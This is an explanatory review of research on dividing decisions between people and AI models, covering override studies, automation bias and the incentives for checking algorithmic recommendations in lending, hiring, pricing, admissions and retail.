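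## The case for dividing decisions between people and AI

The evidence for the first two views varies with the kind of case. Human judgement seems to have helped most with complex cases in Peru and with customers on whom the trade credit service had little data. On car loans, however, underwriters lagged furthest behind the algorithm when the loans were complicated. Some researchers conclude that an organisation should decide who does the work and who has the final say separately for each type of case or each step of a decision.

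### Authority as a reason to investigate

One argument for this view is that people work harder on decisions that are theirs to make. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate so that an AI does the boss's checking at no cost per case. When the AI can work out what the options are worth, it picks the best one for the organisation. The human subordinate may prefer a different option, but she can sometimes learn what the options are worth when the AI can't.

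The organisation first gives the final say to either the person or the AI. The person then decides how much effort to put into investigating. The one without the final say reports any findings to the other, who then chooses. If neither has learned anything, the organisation takes a safe option worth nothing.

Suppose a purchasing manager is choosing a supplier. The best supplier for the company is worth 100 to it, and her own favourite is worth 90 to it. To her, the company's favourite is worth half as much as her own. Let E be the chance that the AI works out what the suppliers are worth, and e the chance that she does. The company's expected payoff is

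e × 90 + (1 − e) × E × 100 if she has the final say, and

E × 100 + (1 − E) × e × 90 if the AI has it.

If e were the same in both cases, the company would always do better by giving the AI the final say, by 10 × e × E. But e depends on who has the final say. When the AI has it, her investigation matters only if the AI fails. When she has the final say, her investigation also matters if the AI succeeds, because she can then pick her own favourite instead of the company's. Under the simplest assumptions about the cost of effort, e is 1 − E when the AI has the final say and 1 − E/2 when she does. The company's payoffs are then as follows.

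| Chance that the AI works out the values (E) | Manager has the final say | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 77.6 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 72.4 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 83.6 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 95 | 100 |

When the AI succeeds 40% of the time, the company earns more by leaving the decision to the manager, even though the AI's choices suit the company better. This is because the manager learns the values 80% of the time if she has the final say, but only 60% of the time if she doesn't. The AI should take over only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time.

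The table also shows why a company might prefer a less reliable AI. If the manager has the final say, raising the AI's reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the company 3 worse off, because she relies on it more and investigates less. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which an organisation biases towards options the person dislikes so that she will work harder to avoid them.

These figures exaggerate the problem. Under the simple cost assumption, a manager with no AI always learns everything, which leaves the AI little to add, but real managers miss a lot. The model also leaves out pay. An employer that can reward good results, as the Zhejiang lender tries to do by tracking default rates, can motivate people less wastefully than by buying a bad AI. Athey and colleagues offer no data, so the model is best read as a warning that a more accurate AI does not automatically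 produce better decisions.

The model supports dividing decisions because who has the final say can depend on anything everyone involved can observe. A firm that extends trade credit could let the AI set credit limits for listed companies, where it has plenty of data and E is high, and have its staff set them for private companies.

### Automating, assisting or leaving the AI out

Dividing decisions between people and AI can also make better use of limited staff time. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) presents a mathematical framework for using a fixed amount of staff time where it helps most. The framework assigns each task to the AI alone, to a person with the AI's help, or to a person alone. Automation becomes more attractive when the AI is better at some tasks and people are better at others (between-task complementarity).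 Assistance becomes more attractive when a person and an AI have different strengths on the same task (within-task complementarity).

The framework was tested on data from an experiment in which people classified images with and without an AI. When both kinds of complementarity were present, the best arrangement was to have the AI classify the relatively easy images alone, give people the AI's help on images where people and the AI performed about equally well, and have people classify the relatively difficult images without it.

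An invented example shows the reasoning. An insurer has 100 easy claims, 100 medium ones and 100 hard ones, and its staff have time for 200. These are the numbers that each arrangement would get right:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 98 | 80 | 55 |
| Person alone | 96 | 80 | 75 |
| Person with AI | 98 | 88 | 70 |

People do worse with the AI on hard claims here because its bad advice sometimes misleads them. The insurer does best by automating the easy claims, giving staff AI assistance on the medium ones and leaving the hard ones to staff alone, which gives 261 correct decisions. If the staff had time for only 100 claims, they should take the hard ones, where they would add 20 correct decisions compared with the AI working alone, rather than the medium ones, where they would add 8. Requiring a person to sign off every claim would use up time on easy claims for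 no gain.

The pattern in the image data will not hold everywhere. In the car loan experiment, giving people the hard cases would have been a mistake. An organisation therefore has to measure how well people and the AI perform on its own cases, which it can do only if it later learns the right answers.

Assistance may also become less useful as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines people who misjudge how much an AI's advice overlaps with what they already know. For example, a credit manager who has noticed a customer's late payments may treat a low score as further bad news, even though those payments are why the score is low. If people make this mistake, an AI above a certain level of ability does better alone than a person does with its help. When the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than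 the person alone. Training people to spot the overlap, or designing a screen that separates new information from old, would raise that level.

### Adjusting a forecast slightly

A decision can also be divided within a single case by letting a person adjust the AI's figure by a limited amount. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether this would make people more willing to use an algorithm they knew was imperfect. Participants used nine facts about each high school student to predict how the student had ranked on a standardised maths test. They could base their bonus on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

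In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model if they could not change its predictions. The share rose to 76% if they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. In the second experiment, with 816 people, participants wanted some control but cared surprisingly little about how much. Without any adjustment, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2.

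A third experiment, with 818 people, compared limited with unlimited adjustment. After a first round of predictions, participants saw how well they had done and chose a method for the second round from a short list. Those who adjusted the model by at most 10 percentiles were then off by 17.9 percentiles on average, those who adjusted it freely by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. Letting participants choose their method could distort this comparison, but the groups offered limited adjustment also did better overall than the groups offered free adjustment.

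The model's own predictions were off by 18.2, and participants' limited adjustments did not make them detectably more accurate. This isn't surprising, because participants had only the same nine facts as the model. Being able to adjust the predictions helped by getting people to use the model. An employer that can require staff to use it therefore has less to gain from allowing adjustments, though participants who had to accept the predictions unchanged were less satisfied with the process.

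### Overriding a pricing algorithm

Keeping control can reduce earnings when decisions depend on one another. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants in Germany set prices for competing firms. In each market, two firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who would pay at most 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. A firm that cut its price to 3 would win every customer and earn 180, but its rival could retaliate in the next round.

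The algorithm had learned a strategy for this situation in simulations. It charged 4 until the other firm undercut it, then charged 1 until both firms charged 1 in the same round, and then went back to 4. Some participants had no access to it. Others could let it set all their prices for an entire game of many rounds. A third group could adopt it but override any of its prices. Adoption was voluntary, but the researchers decided whether adopters could override the algorithm.

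Participants adopted the algorithm 53% of the time when this meant giving up control, and 82% of the time when they could override it. Adoption declined over the five games in both groups. The higher adoption did not produce the expected profits. Each firm earned 120 per round when both delegated fully, but only about 69 when both adopted the algorithm with the power to override it.

Overrides kept the price wars going. The algorithm recommended a price of 1 after a firm was undercut, so that both firms could reset, but participants charged more than that in 32% to 43% of such rounds, depending on the game. They also often undercut the recommended price of 4. By the last game, the average market price was 3.1 among participants without an algorithm, 2.7 among those who could delegate fully and 2.2 among those who could override. The lower prices were good for customers, so the overrides made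 decisions worse only from the firms' point of view.

Full delegation was risky too. When one firm delegated and its rival did not, the delegating firm earned 57 per round on average and the rival earned 95. Some rivals repeatedly undercut the algorithm, even though they would have earned more by matching its price.

In the maths test experiments, changing one prediction had no effect on the others. In the pricing game, however, the strategy worked only if both firms followed it from one round to the next, so a person who took back the decision in a single round could spoil the strategy for the rest. An organisation that wants to divide the steps of a decision between people and AI should check how far those steps depend on one another. Annual budgets and negotiations, for example, look more like the pricing game than the maths test.

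### Rationing overrides

An employer can also limit how many times staff depart from a model, instead of how far. Hoffman and colleagues discussed such a cap for hiring managers, and the participants who could overrule only 10 of 20 test predictions readily accepted theirs. *Budgeting Discretion* shows mathematically that a person with a fixed number of overrides for a fixed period should use one only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it for later.

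Suppose a caseworker has two cases and one override left, and overriding has an even chance of helping in each case. If every helpful override gains 10, saving hers for the second case is worth 5 on average, so she should use it on the first case if it would help there. Now suppose that nine in ten helpful overrides gain only 2 and one in ten gains 100. Saving the override is then worth 5.9 on average, so she should wait if overriding the first case would gain only 2.

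Her choices depend on how unequal the gains are. Multiplying all the gains by ten would not change her choices, because the value of waiting would also be ten times as large. A cap on overrides therefore suits jobs in which staff occasionally know something decisive, like the broken leg, and can recognise it. It suits jobs with many small, similar improvements much less well, because staff would soon run out of overrides and miss the remaining improvements.

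The study's data from homeless services in St. Louis do not test such a cap, because the caseworkers had no formal limit on overrides and the researchers built the decision tree afterwards from the caseworkers' own placements between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers did become less likely to move households down to emergency shelter after places in transitional housing had opened up, which fits the idea that they ration their overrides. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. Caseworkers may have been using up their overrides early in the week, but harder cases may also have built up over the weekend.

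### What managers hand over

Managers who use language models often decide for themselves which work to hand over. Schatz and Blaschke (2026), in *Manager-AI Agency Dyads in Skilled Crafts*, studied how managers at 16 small and medium-sized craft firms in Germany used generative AI. They found three patterns of use. In what they call execution, the AI helps carry out a task; in sparring, it extends the manager's own reasoning; and in representation, it helps the firm communicate on a larger scale. What prompted managers to delegate and how they split the work with the AI depended on the context, so the same manager need not treat all work alike.

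Sparring, in which a manager discusses a plan with a language model, is the use most relevant to who decides. The manager keeps the final choice, but the model may supply options or objections that shape it. When she uses the model for execution or representation, she may give up less influence over the firm's direction, though a badly worded message to a customer can still do damage. The study is qualitative and shows how managers with little time divide their work. It did not measure the quality of decisions, so it can't show whether they divide the work well.

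### Knowing which cases to hand over

The main objection to this view is that somebody must first judge which cases should go to people and which to the AI, and people are often bad at this. A simple rule is for people to do the task themselves when they are sure of the answer and hand it over otherwise. Handing over a case they would have got wrong can't reduce the number of correct answers, but the rule works only if they know which cases those are.

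Suppose a person would classify 70 of 100 images correctly and an AI 80, and the AI would be right on half of the 30 images she would get wrong. If she hands over exactly those 30, together they get 85 right, more than either would alone. If she hands over 30 at random, they get only 73 right on average, fewer than the 80 the AI would get right if she gave it all 100.

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested dividing image classification between people and an AI that was more accurate than they were. When the AI chose which images to pass to people, the combined result was better than the AI's alone, even when the people were poor classifiers. There was no such benefit when people chose which images to pass to the AI. Algorithm aversion does not explain this, because the participants seemed to appreciate the AI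 and tried to follow a sensible rule for delegating. However, they misjudged their own abilities. An earlier draft, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), reports that teaching people the rule improved their results only slightly.

Better information can help people decide what to hand to an AI. In *Enhancing AI Use*, a later experiment on the same problem, participants chose which of 100 images to hand over. Some saw how certain the AI was before they chose, some saw afterwards whether it had been right, and some saw both. The combined performance of people and AI improved only when participants saw both, and the share of images they handed over rose from about 20% to 29%. Either kind of information alone had no effect on performance or made it worse. The benefit appeared mainly in the second half of the task, which suggests that people needed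 practice. A manager who makes a few large decisions a year, and learns the results much later if at all, would get little of this practice.

An organisation could instead let the AI decide the cases where its estimated chance of being right is high, and pass the others to people. The image experiments support this approach, but it has a serious weakness where private information matters, because a model's estimate of its own accuracy cannot account for a fact missing from its data. The formula in the broken-leg example gave its prediction a high probability, so a system that passed on only uncertain cases would probably not have sent that one to the family doctor.

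## The case that the model decides in practice

A system that passes only some cases to people has made an important decision before anyone reviews a case. According to the fourth view, much the same happens when a person approves every case. If a model has searched for the options, discarded most of them and ranked the rest, the person who approves the top one has formal authority but little real authority.

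Suppose a model cuts 200 job applicants to a shortlist of five, and a manager hires one of the five. The model has made 195 of the 199 rejections, but the manager would have made most of those herself. A better measure of the model's influence is how often the shortlist includes the person she would have picked from all 200. If it does 60% of the time, the model has changed 40% of hires before she reads an application. Her override rate doesn't measure this, because she never sees the people she might have preferred.

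She could ask for the full pile, but like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's paper, she has little reason to check good advice. The view assumes that a list steers the person who chooses from it and that people seldom check what they approve, but it doesn't assume that managers are lazy.

### Green's argument against human oversight

The policy researcher Ben Green made a well-known version of this case about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. The policies depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argued that the evidence mostly suggests they can't.

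Green also argued that such a rule can do harm by making a bad algorithm easier to adopt. Instead of defending an unreliable risk score, an agency can say that an official makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites Green's work as showing that oversight requirements have repeatedly lent legitimacy to systems whose underlying problems remained.

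Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works, and then to submit this evidence to public review. He did not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. A child welfare hotline could show that its oversight works by testing how often its staff catch wrong scores. Allegheny County accidentally ran something like this test when its model malfunctioned, and its staff caught some but not all of the wrong scores.

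### Ranked lists and shortlists

The cleanest evidence on ranking comes from lists in random order, where position is unrelated to quality. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, used to email a weekly list of its new papers in effectively random order. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited. Many of the readers were professional economists choosing papers in their own field.

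Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) helps to explain such effects. The travel site Expedia had shown some visitors hotels in random order. Position affected which hotels people clicked on, but not which of those they booked. The order seems to have affected what people looked at more than how they judged it. If the same is true of managers, a manager who reads all five applications on a shortlist should be little affected by their order, but would still be affected by the filter that selected them.

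Neither list came from an AI that presented one option as the best. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested something closer to that in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. When participants had no AI, or one with no racial preference, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. But the candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little else to base their choices on. The AI might have less influence on a recruiter choosing between a strong candidate and a weak one.

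The Boston restaurant inspectors were harder to influence and mostly kept to their own picks. They had already ranked the restaurants before they saw the city's list. A manager who asks a language model for three possible markets to enter may have no preferences beforehand.

A recommendation can also become the default because colleagues expect people to follow it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 American workers and sorts the AI systems they used into three roles. In healthcare, AI was an assistant, and doctors still made the decision. In banking, it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and staff explained the result to customers. In the third role, manager, workers were expected to follow the AI's output and had to justify any departure from it. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs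 defending."

That director kept the formal right to choose, but disagreeing took more work than agreeing. In the same interviews, a worker at a large chain said colleagues followed the scheduling system for a while after each inspection, then went back to doing what they liked. With 16 interviews, the study can show how a recommendation gains authority at work but not how often this happens.

### Accepting wrong answers

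A person who approves a recommendation may have checked it and found it sound, or may have simply accepted it. To tell which, researchers look at what people do when the recommendation is wrong.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, reports an online experiment with 292 people. Participants got help with a prediction task from an algorithm or from another person, and some could adjust the recommendation. Being able to adjust it made people more willing to choose the algorithm, as in the maths test experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. But participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, where adjusting would have helped most.

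One possible reason is that the cases that were hard for the algorithm were also hard for people. A person needs some idea of the right answer to see that a forecast is far off. The Allegheny staff could get one from the call and the county's records, but the participants in the online experiment had much less to compare the algorithm's figure with.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people short reasoning puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants with access chose to consult it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people with access were 25 percentage points more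 accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

The 15-point drop is over-reliance in the strict sense, because people accepted wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their later experiments added time pressure, and then payment and feedback for each puzzle (also discussed in Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, 2026). Payment and feedback improved people's performance, but wrong chatbot answers still made them less accurate.

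Accepting the chatbot's answers was not a foolish policy overall. If those two effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's reliability, having it would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, since

25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625.

Today's language models do far better than that on such puzzles. People can therefore benefit from an AI that determines most of their answers, so the fourth view can hold even when the decisions are good.

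### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when they expect the AI to be right, a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with professional recruiters and predictive models, before language models were common in recruitment. The experiment has become a standard reference on over-reliance, but its results are more mixed than its title suggests.

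Dell'Acqua starts from a simple model of effort. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 to a recruiter and checking the AI's recommendation takes effort worth 10 to her. If the AI has a 15% chance of being wrong about a candidate, checking gains her 15 on average, so she checks. If a better AI has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking gains her 5 on average, less than the effort is worth, so she accepts the recommendation unchecked. Assuming that checking always reveals the truth, her accuracy falls from 100% to 95% because the AI improved. Her accuracy rises again as the AI approaches perfection, so the relationship between the AI's accuracy and hers is U-shaped.

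For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each. They had to decide, based only on mathematical ability, whether to interview each applicant for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

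One group of recruiters had no AI. Each of the other groups had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate theirs was. The recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The analysis uses the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the recruiters |
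|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% |
| Better | 85% | 74% |
| Perfect | Over 99% | 85% |

The recruiters with the weaker AI were right slightly more often than those with the better one, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A second measure, scored from 1 to 10, also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision. The group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 higher on it, a result near the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance, but the second result is still weak evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions.

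The time recruiters spent on each application is clearer evidence. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds, those with the better AI spent about the same, and those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds more. The better AI did not detectably make recruiters less careful than they would have been alone, but the weaker one seems to have made them more careful, perhaps because they knew it was wrong a quarter of the time. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

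Over-reliance also can't explain why the recruiters in the table who had the better AI were right only 74% of the time, when they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted everything it recommended. Recruiters with a practically perfect AI were right only 85% of the time, even though they knew how good it was. Both groups lost accuracy by overriding good recommendations, much as the hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues did. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't account for this because it assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of the applications.

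### Explanations that persuade

One common remedy for over-reliance is to have the AI explain its recommendation, so that the person can judge its reasoning. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this on entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), identifies the model as GPT-4 and 72 of the evaluators as experts.

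Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without, particularly when it recommended rejection. One group with AI saw only the recommendation, and the other also saw a rationale for it. Both groups made better decisions than the group without AI. The rationales made people more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions further. Evaluators were swayed by how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria. A language model can write a coherent case for a wrong answer, so coherence is a poor guide to whether a recommendation is right.

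Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a stronger conclusion from what appears to be the same experiment. In that account, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, because rationales discouraged people from overriding the model when it was wrong. The two accounts disagree on whether explanations cancelled the benefit of the AI, so it is safer to conclude only that explanations added no benefit. The experiment also judged decisions against the opinion of a separate expert panel, not by whether the innovation later succeeded.

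Rejections are the more worrying part of the result, because the judges at the next stage never see a strong idea that was wrongly rejected, whereas somebody will probably notice a weak one that was wrongly advanced. Lane and colleagues found some evidence that the rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

Experts worked more sceptically. In Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux says they looked for evidence for or against the AI's suggestions and ended up agreeing with it most of the time. This doesn't show that they deferred to the AI, since a person who carefully checks good advice will usually agree with it. But the checking took time, and the AI did not speed up their work.

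In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found a similar pattern in classification tasks. Narratives written by a language model made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate.

Checking an explanation can also be as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Studying the summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people tended to just accept the AI's answer. An explanation should help more when checking it takes less work than doing the task, as when it points to the one clause in a contract that causes a problem. A four-page rationale for entering a new market doesn't save a manager work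 in this way.

Some people would rather not see the explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers on real requests for $10,000. They could find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment, which gave them a reason to use the prediction but no reason to check whether it was fair.

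### Why better AI makes checking harder to reward

An employer might respond by paying people to check the AI's work. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose it costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort to check a recommendation, and checking always reveals a mistake. The employer can't see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final decision turns out to be right. If the AI is usually right, she will usually get the bonus without checking. Checking is worth her while only if

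bonus × chance that the AI is wrong ≥ cost of checking.

Suppose also that each mistake costs the employer $500.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Smallest bonus that makes her check | Average loss that checking prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 | $100 |
| 5% | $20 | $25 |
| 1% | $100 | $5 |

Every checked decision is right, so the employer pays the bonus on every case. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a $5 bonus prevents an average loss of $100. When it is wrong only 1% of the time, the employer would have to pay $100 per case to prevent an average loss of $5. The employer will therefore let the mistakes through, even though the loss that checking would prevent is five times the cost of the effort.

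The employer could cut her basic pay to make up for the bonus, but this would amount to fining her $100 for each mistake, which few employees would accept. The employer could instead pay her only for the AI's mistakes that she catches. A $100 reward for each would average just $1 per case when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. But the employer would need to know which overrides were right, and would have to stop people from overriding good recommendations in the hope of a reward. The outcome was known within months in the car loan study and on the day of the visit in the restaurant study, but the outcome of a decision about strategy may never be clear.

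A third option is to plant mistakes. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons among the X-rays of real bags, which makes threats more common and shows who is paying attention. A bank could add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to each loan officer's queue and correct them before they affected anyone. The results would also give the bank the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce.

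A professional may check a recommendation even without a bonus, because she takes pride in her work or fears a bad outcome. But following the recommendation can also protect her from blame, as it may for a bail judge. The example shows only why an employer can't rely on a bonus alone.

### Admissions officers and other experts

The best evidence against the fourth view comes from the field experiment by Lee, Alvero and colleagues at a selective American university. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a predictive model's estimate of the chance of admission. The researchers built two models from slightly different years of past data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw.

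If the score were making the decision, applicants should have been admitted noticeably more often when officers happened to see the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it should have if officers were following them. The researchers also found no effect among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or a 10.

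The data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still change an applicant's chances by about a quarter. In nearly half of the cases where the scores differed, the gap was only one step out of ten, so officers may have sensibly ignored it.

The university's process also limited the score's influence. Officers used it as a rough guide to which applications to read early or look at again, not as a recommendation to admit or reject, and no score automatically removed anyone. They also had recommendation letters, which the models did not. Lee, Alvero and colleagues say that their design can't show which of these features mattered, or whether officers gave the score little weight or gave it weight but disregarded small differences. The experiment shows that people with formal authority can keep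 real authority too, but it provides little evidence about a system that discards 90% of applications before anyone reads them.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues also describe research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score for each defendant. The scores had some influence on sentencing but did not determine it. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

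Expertise seems to be part of the explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A clinician can compare the AI's answer with her own reading of the image. A manager who relies on AI for a subject she doesn't know is more like the non-experts, however senior she is.

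### What executives say

Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees. The figures come from an August 2026 survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, of 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs at companies with at least 100 employees. The gap between executives and managers is too small to be meaningful in a sample with 503 executives, but the gap between both groups and other employees is far too large to be chance.

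According to *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), 81% of executives also said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, against 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Both answers can be accurate, since a person may check a figure, remain unsure and use it anyway because time is short. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives do this because they are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. Elliott also suggests that AI is good at the summaries and general answers that leaders need, while other workers deal with details that expose its weaknesses. The survey did not test either explanation.

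The figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Haesevoets and colleagues that managers would give a machine about 30% of the weight in a joint decision. But the questions differed, and Charter, unlike the earlier study, surveyed only people who already used AI. The executives it surveyed ranged from vice presidents to founders, so the results don't describe chief executives in particular.

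As Peck notes, the survey measured what executives say about their trust, not whether they follow AI's advice when a decision matters. People may overstate how carefully they check, because checking sounds responsible, and may overstate their trust in AI if their company is promoting it. An experiment can avoid this problem by recording what executives do after consulting a chatbot, as one did with forecasts of a share price. Even accurate survey answers would not show how often executives rely on AI when they shouldn't, because an executive may well be right to trust AI over her own judgement about, for example, the tax rules of a country where she has never worked.

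## When overriding the model improves the decision

The four views part first over whether people improve a decision when they override a model. Settling this requires a figure for what an override is worth:

value of an override = outcome of the final decision − estimated outcome of the recommendation.

### One loan

Chen and colleagues work through an example from the Zhejiang lender. The model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the loan officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan on 1 January 2024 and repaid it by mid-December. The lender made 5,933 yuan after each payment was discounted at the rate Chinese banks charge one another for loans.

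To estimate the profit on the model's terms, Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower with half the credit limit would have drawn half as much. They halve the repayments and recalculate the interest at 15.8%, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan. On this estimate the override earned the lender 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount drawn.

But the borrower drew only 100,000 yuan, which the model's limit would also have allowed. If he needed exactly that much, he would have borrowed it at the higher rate, and the lender would have made twice 3,491 yuan, or 6,982. In that case, the override cost the lender 1,049 yuan. Judging the officer's decision therefore requires guessing what the borrower would have done without the override.

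Chen and colleagues defend their guess by comparing borrowers. Each extra yuan of credit limit goes with about 0.90 yuan of extra borrowing. That is reasonable evidence, but officers may give higher limits to people who have said they want to borrow more. If so, lowering the limit would have reduced borrowing by less than 0.90 yuan for each yuan cut.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The selective labels problem, which also affected the bail trial in Dane County, makes some overrides harder to evaluate than others. A lender learns whether borrowers repay the loans that its officers approve against the model's advice, but not whether the applicants they turn away would have repaid. The lender can therefore tell from its records if its officers are too generous, but not if they are too cautious.

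Court records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and this gap can be large enough to make the records useless on their own. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines how many bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The answer ranges from 98% of the judges, if every defendant they detained would have behaved well after release, to none, if every one would have missed court or been arrested again.

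Researchers can get around the problem by arranging for an organisation to ignore some overrides at random, comparing decision-makers who receive similar cases, or making an assumption in place of the missing data, as Chen and colleagues do.

### New and old car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, persuaded an American car parts retailer to ignore some of its buyers' overrides of a predictive model. The model forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged poor sellers for removal from the shelves. Buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

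Stores that followed the car-parts buyers' overrides of the model were 5.77% less profitable. For products in their growth stage, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overrides lowered profitability overall because most car parts are in their mature or declining stage.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's employer, explains why buyers knew more about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. An independent retailer therefore has almost no sales history for a new part, but its suppliers know how well the part is selling. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talked about this all the time. These conversations add much less for a part with years of sales history.

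The retailer could use this result to decide which overrides to accept. If growth-stage products bring in a tenth of its profit, overrides must have reduced profit on everything else by about 9% to produce the total loss of 5.77%. Accepting overrides only for growth-stage products would then earn the retailer about 2.3% more than following the model throughout. Kesavan and Kushwaha had in mind a different division, in which buyers choose the range of products and the algorithm distributes them among the stores.

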